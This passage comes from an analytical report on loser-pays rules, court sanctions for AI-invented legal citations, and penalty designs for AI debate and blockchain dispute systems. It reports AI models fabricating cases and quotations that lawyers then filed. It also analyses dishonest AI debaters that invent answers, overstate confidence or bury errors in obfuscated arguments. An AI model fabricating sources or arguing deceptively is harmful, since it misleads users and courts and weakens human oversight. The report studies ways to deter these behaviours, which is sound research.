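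Most lawsuits never reach trial, because settling saves both sides money. A case goes to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is much higher than the defendant's. With a claim for 100 and total costs of 30, settlement fails under the American rule, where each side pays its own costs, if the estimates differ by at least 30 percentage points. Under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs, a gap of about 23 points is enough. Optimistic parties each expect the other to pay the costs, so together they underestimate what a trial will cost them. In Shavell's model, the English rule may therefore reduce the number of weak suits but send a larger share of the remaining ones to trial.

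### Charging a party for the work it caused

American courts can also make a party pay for particular kinds of misconduct. Under Federal Rule 11, anyone who presents a document to a federal court certifies that they believe, among other things, that it isn't meant to harass anyone or cause delay, that its legal arguments aren't frivolous, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them. They must base this belief on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", according to the text quoted by EDRM, an organisation concerned with electronic evidence. A lawyer who checked properly can be wrong without breaking the rule. Judges have applied it to lawyers who filed citations invented by AI.

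According to Florida Justice, a legal website, the rule requires a party seeking sanctions to send its motion to the opponent 21 days before filing it, which gives the opponent a chance to back down. It also limits sanctions to what is enough to deter a repetition. An earlier version had no grace period. Critics complained that this gave lawyers a reason to keep defending positions they had found to be unsupported, since dropping a position could look like an admission.

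Rule 37(c)(2) comes closer to charging for refutation itself. Before a trial, one party can ask the other to admit that a fact is true or a document genuine. If the other party doesn't admit it and the first party later proves it, the first party can ask for the reasonable expenses of doing so, including lawyers' fees. According to the text in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010), the court "must so order" unless an exception applies. There are four exceptions:

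- The request was objectionable.
- The fact was of no substantial importance.
- The party that failed to admit it had reasonable grounds to think it might win on the point.
- There was some other good reason for not admitting it.

Two cases show that these exceptions can decide whether a party has to pay. In *Afcan et al v. United States of America* (2011), the plaintiff had to prove the standard of care at trial because the government hadn't admitted it, and the federal district court in Alaska found sanctions appropriate. In another case against the government, the trial judge denied a plaintiff named Su fees, finding that the fact the government hadn't admitted was not substantially important and that there was another good reason for not admitting it. The Ninth Circuit (2018), a federal appeals court, upheld the denial of fees and accepted the judge's view that both sides could have made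 valid arguments on the point. A party therefore doesn't owe money just because its denial of a fact was wrong and took work to disprove.

In *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017), the Supreme Court limited how much courts can charge a party under their general power to punish bad faith. The Haeger family had sued Goodyear, a tyre company, after their motorhome crashed, and Goodyear had withheld test results for the tyre. The trial judge ordered Goodyear's side to pay $2.7 million, everything the family had spent on the case since Goodyear's first dishonest response. The Supreme Court ruled that a court using this power can make a party compensate its opponent only for legal fees that the opponent wouldn't have paid without the misconduct. Somebody who brings an entire case in bad faith may still owe the full cost of defending it.

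This limit requires a court to estimate what would have happened if the party had behaved honestly. The Haegers would have spent something on lawyers anyway, so they could recover only the extra spending. A rule that makes the loser pay all the costs avoids this estimate, but it also charges people who lost an honest disagreement.

### Florida's loser-pays experiment

Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice suits over injuries that occurred between July 1980 and October 1985. Doctors had campaigned for the law to deter weak claims. By 1985 they were campaigning to repeal it, partly because a doctor who lost a case had been billed several million dollars for the plaintiff's legal fees.

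Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that plaintiffs under the English rule won more often at trial, won more money and received larger settlements. They concluded that the claims were better on the whole. In a 1990 paper, they had found that plaintiffs dropped more claims under the rule, which suggests that it screened out weak ones.

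Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, re-examined the experiment with more years of data. They also found that plaintiffs who went to trial did better, but their results differed from the earlier ones on how many claims people dropped or settled.

| | Hughes and Snyder, American rule | Hughes and Snyder, English rule | Helland and Yoon, American rule | Helland and Yoon, English rule |
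|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that plaintiffs dropped | 43.5% | 53.9% | 35.6% | 32.9% |
| Settlements, among claims not dropped | 81.1% | 87.6% | 79.4% | 74.2% |
| Wins for the plaintiff at trial | 11.4% | 21.6% | 17.1% | 25.2% |

These figures imply opposite effects on the number of trials. In the older study, the share of all claims that went to trial fell from about 10.7% to 5.7%. In the newer one, the share that a court decided, with or without a full trial, rose from about 13% to 17%. *Greater Justice, Lower Cost*, Gryphon's think-tank report in favour of loser-pays rules, relies on the older figures.

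Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Helland and Yoon left out claims that never reached a court, which plaintiffs drop more often. But when they included those claims and used the same period as Hughes and Snyder, they still found that plaintiffs dropped fewer claims under the English rule (49.6%) than under the American rule (57.7%). They suspect that Hughes and Snyder's settlement figures reflect a change over time, because some of the American-rule cases in that older study dated from the mid-1970s, when more claims went to trial anyway.

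Awards under the English and American rules are difficult to compare if the English rule changes which cases go to trial. Helland and Yoon estimated that about a fifth of the English-rule cases that courts decided would have settled under the American rule. Nobody can tell which cases these were, so they tested two extremes. They removed the cases with the largest awards in one calculation and those with the smallest in the other, and each time compared the rest with trials under the American rule.

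The median award under the English rule was between $334,639 and $685,172 in 2011 dollars, so even the low end of the range was above the American rule's $225,071. The average award was between $420,813 and $1,166,449, compared with $570,414 under the American rule, so it may have risen or fallen. The average settlement was $321,401 under the English rule and at most $268,186 under the American rule for comparable cases. But when Helland and Yoon allowed for the possibility that the rule also affected which claims people dropped, the settlement result no longer held under the most extreme assumptions.

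Their method assumes that any two opponents who would settle under the English rule would also settle under the American rule. This follows from Shavell's model if the two sides agree on the size of the award and don't mind risk. If Hughes and Snyder are right that settlements became more common, the assumption fails for many cases and the bounds may be wrong. Both studies found that plaintiffs who went to trial did better, so the evidence for that is fairly strong. The evidence from Florida that the rule made people give up bad claims is much weaker.

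Plaintiffs did react to the rule. Among people injured in 1984, filings jumped in August and September 1985, just before the rule ended. A smaller rush came just before it began in 1980. Shavell's model could explain both if people with strong claims hurried to use the rule in 1985 and people with weak claims hurried to avoid it in 1980, but Helland and Yoon didn't compare the quality of the two groups' claims.

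### Poor and cautious plaintiffs

The main fairness objection to the English rule is that it also deters people with good claims who can't afford to lose. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Backgrounder* (2025), which opposes the rule, says that nearly every US state rejects it. Alaska is an exception and has had a form of fee-shifting since 1900.

Shavell models how caution affects the decision to sue. In one of his examples, a plaintiff has $5,000 in savings and a claim for $10,000. The plaintiff's legal costs would be $1,000 and the defendant's $1,500. The plaintiff values money by its square root, so losing a dollar hurts more than gaining one helps. The table extends the example to the English rule.

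| Rule | Lowest chance of winning at which a risk-neutral plaintiff sues | Lowest chance at which the cautious plaintiff sues |
|---|---|---|
| American | 10% | 13.5% |
| English | 20% | 28.6% |

Caution raises the threshold by 3.5 percentage points under the American rule and by 8.6 under the English rule. If two people each have a 25% chance of winning under the English rule, the one who can easily bear a loss would sue and the other wouldn't. Caution also makes people more willing to settle, especially under the English rule, where a trial is riskier. This could explain why Hughes and Snyder found more settlements.

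One remedy is to limit what the loser has to pay. In *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation*, Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues (2021) studied a specialist English intellectual property court that introduced such a cap. The number of patent cases filed there rose afterwards, and larger plaintiffs spent less on each case. The cap seems to have made suing less daunting, though the rise in filings doesn't show whether the additional claims had merit.

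This objection matters less for debate than for courts, because an AI debater has no savings to protect and training that rewards a high average score gives it no obvious reason to be cautious. A charge can still deter an honest debater from objecting when it is unsure of its case.

### Higher spending on each case

Loser-pays rules can make trials more expensive. In Braeutigam and colleagues' model, each side's chance of winning depends partly on how much it spends. Suppose a claim is for 100, each side has already spent 15, and the plaintiff has an even chance of winning. Under the American rule, where each side pays its own costs, spending 1 more is worthwhile if it raises the plaintiff's chance by at least 1 percentage point. Under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs, a rise of 0.38 points is enough. This is because winning now also saves the plaintiff 30 in costs,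 making it worth 130, and there is a 50% chance that the defendant will pay for the extra work.

*An Experimental Analysis of the Structure of Legal Fees*, by Coughan and Plott, tested this in laboratory games that resembled lawsuits. Participants spent significantly more at trial under the English rule than under the American rule. They went to trial less often, contrary to Shavell's prediction for parties who don't mind risk, but still spent more per dispute on average.

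Hughes and Snyder's 1990 paper estimated that the English rule in Florida added $13,214 to defence costs in cases that went to trial and $7,632 in cases that settled, or roughly $35,000 and $20,000 in 2011 dollars. Helland and Yoon couldn't confirm either increase. They put the average defence cost across all cases decided by a court at between $21,478 and $52,976 under the English rule, compared with $45,995 under the American rule.

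More legal spending can help when it pays for finding evidence the judge would otherwise lack, because judges depend on the parties for information, as Braeutigam and colleagues note. If both sides hire equally persuasive lawyers, the judge learns nothing and the case costs more.

### When the judge is wrong

A loser-pays rule charges the wrong side whenever the court makes a mistake. If total costs are 30 and the court is right 95% of the time, the side that deserves to win expects to pay 1.5 and the other side expects to pay 28.5. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' debates were right 57.6% of the time. At that rate, the side that deserves to win would expect to pay 12.7 and the other side 17.3, a difference of only 4.6.

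Even a well-informed plaintiff can rarely be certain of the verdict. Bebchuk and Chang show in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory* that, because of this uncertainty, neither the American nor the English rule leads plaintiffs to sue exactly when they should. Plaintiffs may bring frivolous suits when legal costs are small compared with the amount at stake, and may not bring good ones when costs are large.

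A court can reduce the damage by shifting costs only in clear cases. In ancient Athens, a losing party paid a penalty only if it failed to win a minimum number of the jury's votes. *Optimal Fee-Shifting Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno, 2016) gives this example and notes that no country uses the English rule in its pure form and that most courts consider the strength of each side's case. In the paper's model, the English rule leads to more accurate decisions than the American rule when court fees are low, and to less accurate ones when fees are high. The best rule may be an intermediate one that shifts costs only when the evidence is strong.

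Such a rule still depends on how often the judge is right when the case looks clear. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were wrong a quarter of the time. If a court with that error rate shifted costs of 30 to the loser, the side that deserved to win would pay 7.5 on average.

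## Who pays when a court filing cites invented cases

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier judgments. If a lawyer asks an AI model for one, the model may invent a case with a plausible name, reference number and summary. The lawyer often believes the case is real, and so isn't lying by citing it. Courts have had to decide who should look for these fabricated citations and who should pay for exposing them.

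### How hard it is to expose an invented case

An invented case is usually easy to expose. In 2024, a barrister acting for Frederick Ayinde, a homeless man in London, cited five invented cases in a claim against Haringey council. One of them, *El Gendi*, was supposedly about emergency housing, but its reference number belongs to a judgment about a charity's business rates (Sharp, 2025, *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*). Anyone can look up the number on the National Archives website.

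Invented quotations from real cases take longer to expose than invented cases, because a search for the case will find it. In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief were made up, though most of the cases existed. The brief quoted one judgment as condemning "frivolous litigation tactics", but a word search is enough to show that neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in it.

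When a filing misdescribes a real case, somebody has to read the judgment to catch the error. The *Noland* brief cited *Peake v. Underwood* for the claim that courts can sanction a party for filing a second motion to end a case when it has no new facts. *Peake* does discuss sanctions, but for a frivolous pleading, so searching the judgment for "sanctions" would seem to confirm the citation.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material and classifies the errors by type. Of the 50 newest entries in early May 2026, 48 gave the type of error. Forty-two of those involved something wholly invented, and only one involved a real case that was misdescribed and no other error. These counts probably depend more on which errors courts notice than on which errors AI models make.

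A filer who has cited a real case can show that it exists by sending a copy. Haringey's lawyers asked for copies of the five cases and never got them. But the copy has to come from a source the filer doesn't control. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the court ordered a lawyer to produce the cases he had cited, and he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

### The number of known cases

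Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the database listed 2,184 decisions on October 12, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Of the US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The table combines this count with earlier ones from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and Charlotin's own page.

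| Date of count | Decisions listed | Average added per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | – |
| Late December 2025 | 712 | About 80 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | About 160 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 | About 150 |

The database lists decisions in which a court discussed the problem, so it leaves out most accusations that no court confirmed and any inventions that nobody noticed. It also counts warnings, so an entry doesn't always mean that a court punished someone. Stanford CIS, which analysed the lawyers in the database, cautioned that its sample wasn't comprehensive and had become outdated almost immediately.

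### Who found the fabrications and who received the money

In *Noland*, the plaintiff's lawyer hadn't read the cases that his AI tools cited. The court found the invented cases itself and fined him $10,000. The money went to the court, which had spent time looking for the cases and then had to research the issues without the plaintiff's help. The court called the sum conservative, because the lawyer was remorseful and said he hadn't meant to deceive anyone.

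The defendants asked for all their legal fees and got none, though they received their ordinary appeal costs. The court denied the fees partly because the defendants hadn't alerted it to the fabrications, and had apparently learned of them only when it ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain himself. The other reason was that they hadn't filed a statement of their fees.

Commentators concentrated on the first reason. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) called checking an opponent's citations "a form of financial self-defense". A University of Wisconsin–Madison law library blog (2025) also described a new risk to fee awards. But the second reason might have been enough on its own, since a court can't easily reimburse an unknown sum. The opinion describes no duty to check citations other than the filing lawyer's.

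In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case, State Farm hadn't found the fabrications either but still received some of its legal fees. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, to settle a dispute over documents. About 9 of the 27 citations in the plaintiff's brief were wrong. Wilner found the authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, so he looked them up and discovered that two didn't exist. He told the lawyers, who removed those two but resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors.

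Wilner's fees for dealing with this came to about $26,100. Looking up two cases can account for little of that. He also had to issue orders, read the lawyers' explanations, hold a hearing and write the ruling. State Farm had advanced his fees, so he ordered the plaintiff's law firms to reimburse it. State Farm's own fees for its brief and the hearing were nearly $25,000, but he awarded only $5,000 of that because he thought full payment wasn't needed to deter others. He also refused the plaintiff the documents she had asked for.

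In *Ayinde*, the opponent did find the fabrications. When Haringey council asked about the five cases, the other side called the problems "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. Ritchie (2025), in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. Under English law, a judge can make lawyers pay such "wasted costs" if three conditions hold:

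- The lawyers acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently.
- Their conduct caused a party unnecessary costs.
- It is just to make them pay.

Ritchie also cut the costs that the council owed Ayinde from £13,500 to £6,500. In total, the council was £11,000 better off, more than twice the £5,147 it had claimed for its application. It gained this even though it had broken so many court orders that Ritchie barred it from defending the main claim.

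The New York case *Flycatcher* took longer. In June 2025, a lawyer for one defendant, Affable, filed a brief that cited at least 13 nonexistent cases and misquoted eight real ones. A co-defendant's lawyer emailed him a list of the errors. Affable's lawyer then asked the other lawyer to check the corrected draft, which would have meant doing even more of the filer's work. The other lawyer refused and told the court.

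Affable's lawyer submitted two more documents with false citations despite Judge Failla's warnings. In February 2026, she entered judgment against Affable itself and let the co-defendant's lawyer apply for his fees (*Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*). In October, she ordered Affable's lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). He had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

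| Ruling | Who found the fabrications | What the filer's lawyers had to pay | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Noland* | The court | $10,000 | The court |
| *Lacey* | The special master | $31,100 | The opponent, mostly to repay the special master's fees |
| *Ayinde* | The opponent | £4,000 | The opponent |
| *Flycatcher* | A co-defendant's lawyer | Nearly $39,000 | The lawyers who found the fabrications |

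The council in *Ayinde* recovered 78% of what it had claimed for its application, State Farm recovered 20% of its fees, and the *Noland* defendants recovered none of theirs. But the judges gave different reasons, so these rulings don't establish that an opponent must detect a fabrication to be paid.

The courts also treated the underlying arguments differently. The California court decided the *Noland* appeal on its merits anyway, and Ritchie thought at least one of the invented cases supported a good argument. Affable lost its case without a ruling on its arguments. Failla reasoned that clients are bound by what their lawyers do, but the plaintiffs' victory did not depend on whether their claims were right.

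### Lower penalties for admitting the error

Much of the cost in *Lacey* and *Ayinde* arose because lawyers wouldn't answer directly, and appeal courts in 2026 have indicated that being candid can reduce the penalty. Vaquill describes two examples. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said the sanctions would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said they might have received a lesser penalty if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

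Lawyers who remove invented citations also have to correct the arguments that relied on them. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon found that lawyers had deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, and it treated this as a cover-up. The fines and fees came to about $110,000, and the judge called the case a "notorious outlier", according to the ABA Journal.

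State courts have also made filers pay the other side. According to Charlotin's database, Oregon's Court of Appeals struck a brief in *Williams v. Honl* and ordered $8,044 in costs, and Alabama's Supreme Court doubled the costs in *Ibach v. Stewart*, for a total of $17,200.

Sometimes nobody catches invented cases before a judge or arbitrator relies on them. The database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having relied on invented cases in *Payne v. State*, and Georgia's Supreme Court had to vacate the trial court's order and send the case back. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. The parties then had to bear the cost of redoing some of the work.

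### Making the filer check first

The filer can usually check a citation most easily, because they chose the case and know what it is meant to support. If the filer doesn't read the case, the opponent and the judge may both have to. Sharp says in her judgment that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases, and that this also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research. In a second case covered by the judgment, a solicitor relied on his own client's research. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, and a judicial assistant had to go through them all.

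Checking a filing with more AI tools is a poor substitute for reading the cases. Affable's lawyer said he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review. According to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), AI research tools built for lawyers gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, although newer tools may do better.

The UNC Law Library also reports that a southern US state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry in federal courts, so a rule like this mainly specifies what that inquiry must include. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it.

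A court could also require filers to make their citations easier to check. In an English tax case, a tribunal advised people who use AI for research to ask the tool for the specific paragraphs that support each point. A filer who passed these on would save the judge and the opponent from reading whole judgments to check a description.

### Paying people to look

Reimbursing a lawyer for exposing a fabrication doesn't cover the searches that find nothing. If looking up every case in a brief costs $200, and one brief in 50 cites an invented case, finding one costs $10,000 on average. A lawyer who recovers only what was spent on the bad brief gets back $200 plus the cost of reporting it. Opponents may still check because an invented citation can discredit the other side, but a payment larger than the cost of exposing the fabrication, like the one the council received in *Ayinde*, gives them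 a stronger reason.

A reward might attract false accusations, as curl's bounty did. But a lawyer accused of citing a case that doesn't exist can usually answer by sending a link to the judgment, whereas curl's maintainers sometimes needed hours to reject a report. A link won't settle an accusation that the lawyer misdescribed a real case, which can lead to a long argument about what the judgment means.

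Fining the filer and paying the money to the court doesn't reward the opponent for checking the citations, but it makes sense when the court has done the checking, and it avoids paying opponents for work they didn't do. Requiring opponents to check would let careless filers pass on part of their job, including to people who can't afford a lawyer. Sharp's court was reluctant to impose that duty even on a barrister who had advised the filer's side. He had read the documents and apparently hadn't pointed out the invented cases, but the court didn't refer him to his regulator, partly because he hadn't put them before the court himself.

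### Whether sanctions have reduced the problem

There is no good evidence that sanctions have made invented citations less common. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 (about 17 a month), then to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026 (about 39 a month). Worldwide, Charlotin added decisions of all kinds at roughly the same pace in the first months of 2026 as in the following five. Neither trend shows how often a filing contains an invented case, because more people may be using AI and courts may be checking more carefully.

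Decisions also come long after the filings they concern, and a ruling can't have deterred a filing that came before it. In *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025), the California Court of Appeal cited *Noland* when it ordered another lawyer to explain his use of fabricated authority, but the case had begun in 2024, well before the *Noland* ruling. In November 2026, a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers over a brief from the previous year, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. *Flycatcher* involved only one lawyer, but it is clearer evidence that a threat can fail, because he filed more false citations after the judge had warned him.

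The sums are also usually small. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers carry a penalty or fee award of more than a dollar, and the median among those is $3,000. If reading every case in a brief takes ten hours at $300 an hour, skipping the work saves $3,000. For a lawyer with a 10% chance of being caught, checking would be cheaper only if the penalty were more than $30,000. Suspension, embarrassment and losing the case add to the deterrent, but Sharp's court concluded that public criticism would rarely be enough by itself and that professional guidance alone had been "insufficient".

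Courts could make detection much more likely by checking citations automatically as filings arrive. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker that looks for invented material. A court could run such a tool on a random sample of filings each year to measure whether the problem was shrinking, which the database can't show. Filers might respond by checking only that their cases exist. The remaining errors would then mostly be misdescriptions of real judgments, which take the most work to expose.

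## Charging debaters for claims and objections

If courts rarely catch invented citations, only a large penalty makes it worthwhile for a lawyer to check them. An AI debater that makes up answers poses the same problem, but it has no money, so any penalty has to come out of its score. Researchers have proposed two such deductions for debate, one for pursuing a point and one for overstating a probability. Some blockchains require a deposit of money from anyone who makes or disputes a claim.

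### Paying to pursue a point

The rules that OpenAI's team used in 2019 let each debater raise any number of objections without penalty, within a limit of 250 characters. The opponent then conceded or challenged each one. Barnes and colleagues saw that this encouraged bad objections, because a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection with a better chance of success.

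A heavy penalty can also fail, because it doesn't deter a debater that already expects to lose. In the team version of cross-examination, a debater could accuse the opponent of changing an answer to suit the argument. The accuser's teammate then had to tell the opponent's answer from the one the opponent's teammate had given, and a correct guess won the whole debate. A commenter on the post pointed out that even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a team with less than a 50% chance of winning should still make the accusation, since a blind guess is right half the time.

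Barnes and Christiano later added a much smaller charge, the recursion payment, to stop debaters from repeating the same question forever. After each round, both debaters say whether they will pay to choose the next claim. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, one is picked at random.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and each payment is 0.02. A debater with a 10% chance of winning should pay only for a point that raises its chance above 12%, and asking the same question 50 times would cost as much as a win is worth. The judge also learns something from the payment, because a debater with a good argument for a disputed claim should be willing to pay to present it.

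A debater makes the same recursion payment whether its point is right or wrong. In an argument twenty levels deep, an honest objector that paid at every level would spend 0.4 in total. If it had to guess which of two branches to follow at each level, its chance of reaching the error would be about one in a million. Recursion payments stop a debater from stalling, but they don't make an obfuscated argument easier to refute.

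### Scoring stated probabilities

A judge who simply picks the better answer rewards overconfidence. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's answer looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the debates.

Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets its highest average score by reporting the probability it believes. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's finding. In 100 debates like the one above, the overconfident debater would gain 0.02 in each of about 98 and lose 5.3 in each of the other two, ending up 8.6 behind. This works only if the developer trains the debaters to maximise their average score instead of their number of wins.

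The rule needs an addition for claims that depend on each other. Suppose the claimant says that A and B are both true, and the objector knows that one of them is false but not which. If the objector rates each at 50% separately, those ratings seem to imply a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore have the debaters assume in each answer that the claimant's earlier answers are true. The objector then says that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance if A is true.

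An objector can thus earn something for knowing that an error exists, even if it can't find it. The reward shrinks as the claimant hides the error among more steps. Suppose one step in ten is false, the claimant gives every step a 99.99% chance of being correct, and the objector gives every step 90%. If the judge checks a random step, the objector gains 0.6 on average. If only one step in 1,024 is false and the objector accordingly gives every step about 99.9%, it gains only 0.0013. If the judge wrongly faults 2% of correct steps, an honest claimant that gives the same 99.99% ratings loses about 0.045 on average, more than thirty times that gain.

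### Deposits on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public record that many computers keep jointly, so running computations on it is expensive. Arbitrum One reduces the load on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, by processing transactions elsewhere and reporting the results, which Ethereum doesn't recompute. About once an hour, somebody posts an assertion about the results and backs it with a deposit. Anyone then has about seven days to dispute it.

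*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes Arbitrum's original dispute system, which works like the halving version of doubly-efficient debate, with Ethereum as the judge. The two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, and the claimant then has to prove that step to Ethereum. Each side has a clock, as in chess, and loses if its clock runs out. The loser forfeits its deposit.

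The deposits are mainly meant to pay for the trouble a false claim causes. They don't have to make up for errors that nobody can find, because an honest objector can rerun the computation.

A newer system, BoLD, went live for Arbitrum on February 12, 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). Under BoLD, the parties commit to the whole history of the computation, not just its final state. Only one history is correct, so any honest party can continue a dispute that another started, and the honest parties together need only one deposit on the true assertion.

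A disputed computation can have up to 2⁶⁹ steps, so the parties narrow the dispute to a large block of steps, then to a smaller one, then to a single step. Arbitrum states these deposits in ETH, Ethereum's currency, and the dollar figures use the price in its documentation, about $2,560 per ETH.

| What the deposit is for | Amount | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Posting an assertion | 3,600 ETH | $9.2 million |
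| Disputing a large block of steps | 555 ETH | $1.4 million |
| Disputing a smaller block of steps | 79 ETH | $0.2 million |

A dispute on Arbitrum One can delay everyone's withdrawals by another week. In October 2024, the chain held about $3.4 billion of assets that users might want to withdraw. At 5% annual interest, a week's delay would have cost them about $3.27 million, so Arbitrum recommended a deposit of more than $3.7 million for posting an assertion. Honest parties get their deposits back.

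### How many false claims exhaust an honest party

An attacker can also win by making more false claims than honest parties can afford to answer. If the original system had let all disputes run at once, 10 honest parties facing 100 dishonest ones would have had to fight 1,000 disputes. BoLD avoids this multiplication, but the honest side's costs still grow in proportion to the number of false claims.

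In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup estimates these costs for a simpler, single-level version of BoLD. Answering one false claim takes 26 rounds of halving and a final proof, which cost about 1.3 ETH in fees. A defender with 100 ETH for fees could answer 76 false claims but not a 77th. Making 77 claims would cost the attacker 231 ETH if each required a deposit of 3 ETH, and 154,000 ETH if each required 2,000 ETH. The system would repay an honest defender after it won, but the defender needs the money during the dispute.

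A larger deposit limits the number of false claims, but the defender has to put one down too. If the attacker has a budget of T, each deposit is D and answering a claim costs P, the defender needs at most

(T / D) × P + D

which is smallest when D = √(TP). The table applies this to an attacker with 3 million ETH.

| Deposit (ETH) | False claims the attacker can afford | Fees to answer them (ETH) | Fees plus the defender's own deposit (ETH) |
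|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,300,003 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 39,000 | 39,100 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,950 | 3,950 |
| 50,000 | 60 | 78 | 50,078 |

With the best deposit, about 2,000 ETH, the attacker must spend roughly 750 times as much as the defender. BoLD as deployed gives the defender a much smaller advantage, because an attacker that places ten deposits at one level can force the defender to place ten at the next. Ten false assertions would cost the attacker 36,000 ETH and could tie up 5,550 ETH of the defender's money. A defender with 5,000 ETH for these deposits could cover only nine of the ten.

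Arbitrum calculates that attackers have to spend $6.46 for every $1 that honest parties spend. Making attackers spend $1,000 for every $1 would take a deposit of about a million ETH, or $2.56 billion. The deposit rises so steeply because each level's deposit has to be a multiple of the one below it. With three levels, the top deposit has to be roughly 1,000 (10³) times a basic fee to make attackers spend ten times as much as honest parties, but only about 3 times that fee to make them spend the same amount.

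Attackers may also keep an honest party's moves off the blockchain by outbidding it for space. The honest party may have to make about 60 moves in one dispute. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* estimates that it would need at least $12 million to withstand an attacker willing to spend $10 billion on blocking its moves.

### Cheaper ways to answer many claims

Shoup considers a deposit that rises with each new claim, so that the hundredth requires 100 times as much as the first. Against the same attacker, the defender would need about 5,600 ETH instead of 3,950, but the usual deposit would be 1.3 ETH because disputes are rare. A debate could similarly charge little for a first objection and more for each later one.

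In Shoup's cheapest option, the defender answers disputes individually until the attacker has made about ten false claims, then posts a single cryptographic proof of the entire assertion, which costs around 0.8 ETH. This caps the total cost of defending the assertion at about 1.8 ETH, however many false claims the attacker makes. Posting such a proof every hour, whether or not anyone objected, could cost $14 million a year. In a debate, the claimant could likewise defend individual steps at first and write out the full record only if objections kept coming. This would save most of the writing, but it works only for claims whose full record is short enough to write.

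In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), an honest party uses its winnings from each round of disputes to fund about twice as many in the next. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the number of challengers, so the party could answer 1,000 in about ten rounds without adding more of its own money. Dave, a rival to BoLD, also keeps the defender's costs low but takes longer. By Shoup's count, eight false assertions can extend its usual seven days to twelve. Where anyone can take part, a single attacker could make all eight, because it can create as many identities as it can fund, as *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* notes.

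The deposit Dave needs depends on what the delay costs, and Shoup's estimates of that cost vary widely. One false assertion can add a delay of 1.75 days, which would cost users about 200 ETH if everybody wanted to withdraw at once, 24 ETH if the attacker targeted a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH, and 1.4 ETH at the ordinary rate of withdrawals. A developer who based a debater's penalty on the harm a false answer might do would face the same difficulty.

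### Rewarding people who check

Arbitrum One's rules offer honest defenders a full refund of their fees and a reward of 1% of what the attackers forfeit. The reward is small because defenders would otherwise waste effort racing to make each correct move first.

Deciding who deserves a refund is harder than deciding which assertion is true. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* explains that Ethereum can determine which assertion won, but not which of the smaller deposits backed honest claims. Alvarez and colleagues show that the right assertion can even win because an attacker supported it with a false account of the details. Debate has the same problem if an objector raises one real flaw and two invented ones. The verdict on the claimant's answer doesn't show which objections deserve a penalty, so the judge would have to rule on each.

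If a system deters everyone from making false claims, checking claims earns nothing, and honest parties are tempted to leave it to others. Arbitrum suggests "attention challenges" that would reward people for checking. In debate, if a stake deterred nearly all fabrications, the objector would have little to find, and training would rarely reward it for looking. A developer could plant known errors to keep training the objector to look for them.

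### A stake for fabrications

The model in the rest of this section is this report's own illustration, not a published result. A fabrication gains B if it survives and forfeits a stake F if the judge faults it. When the objector challenges a fabrication, the judge faults it with probability s, so on average it earns

(1 − s)B − sF

This is zero or less, and a claimant gains nothing by fabricating, if

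F ≥ B(1 − s) / s

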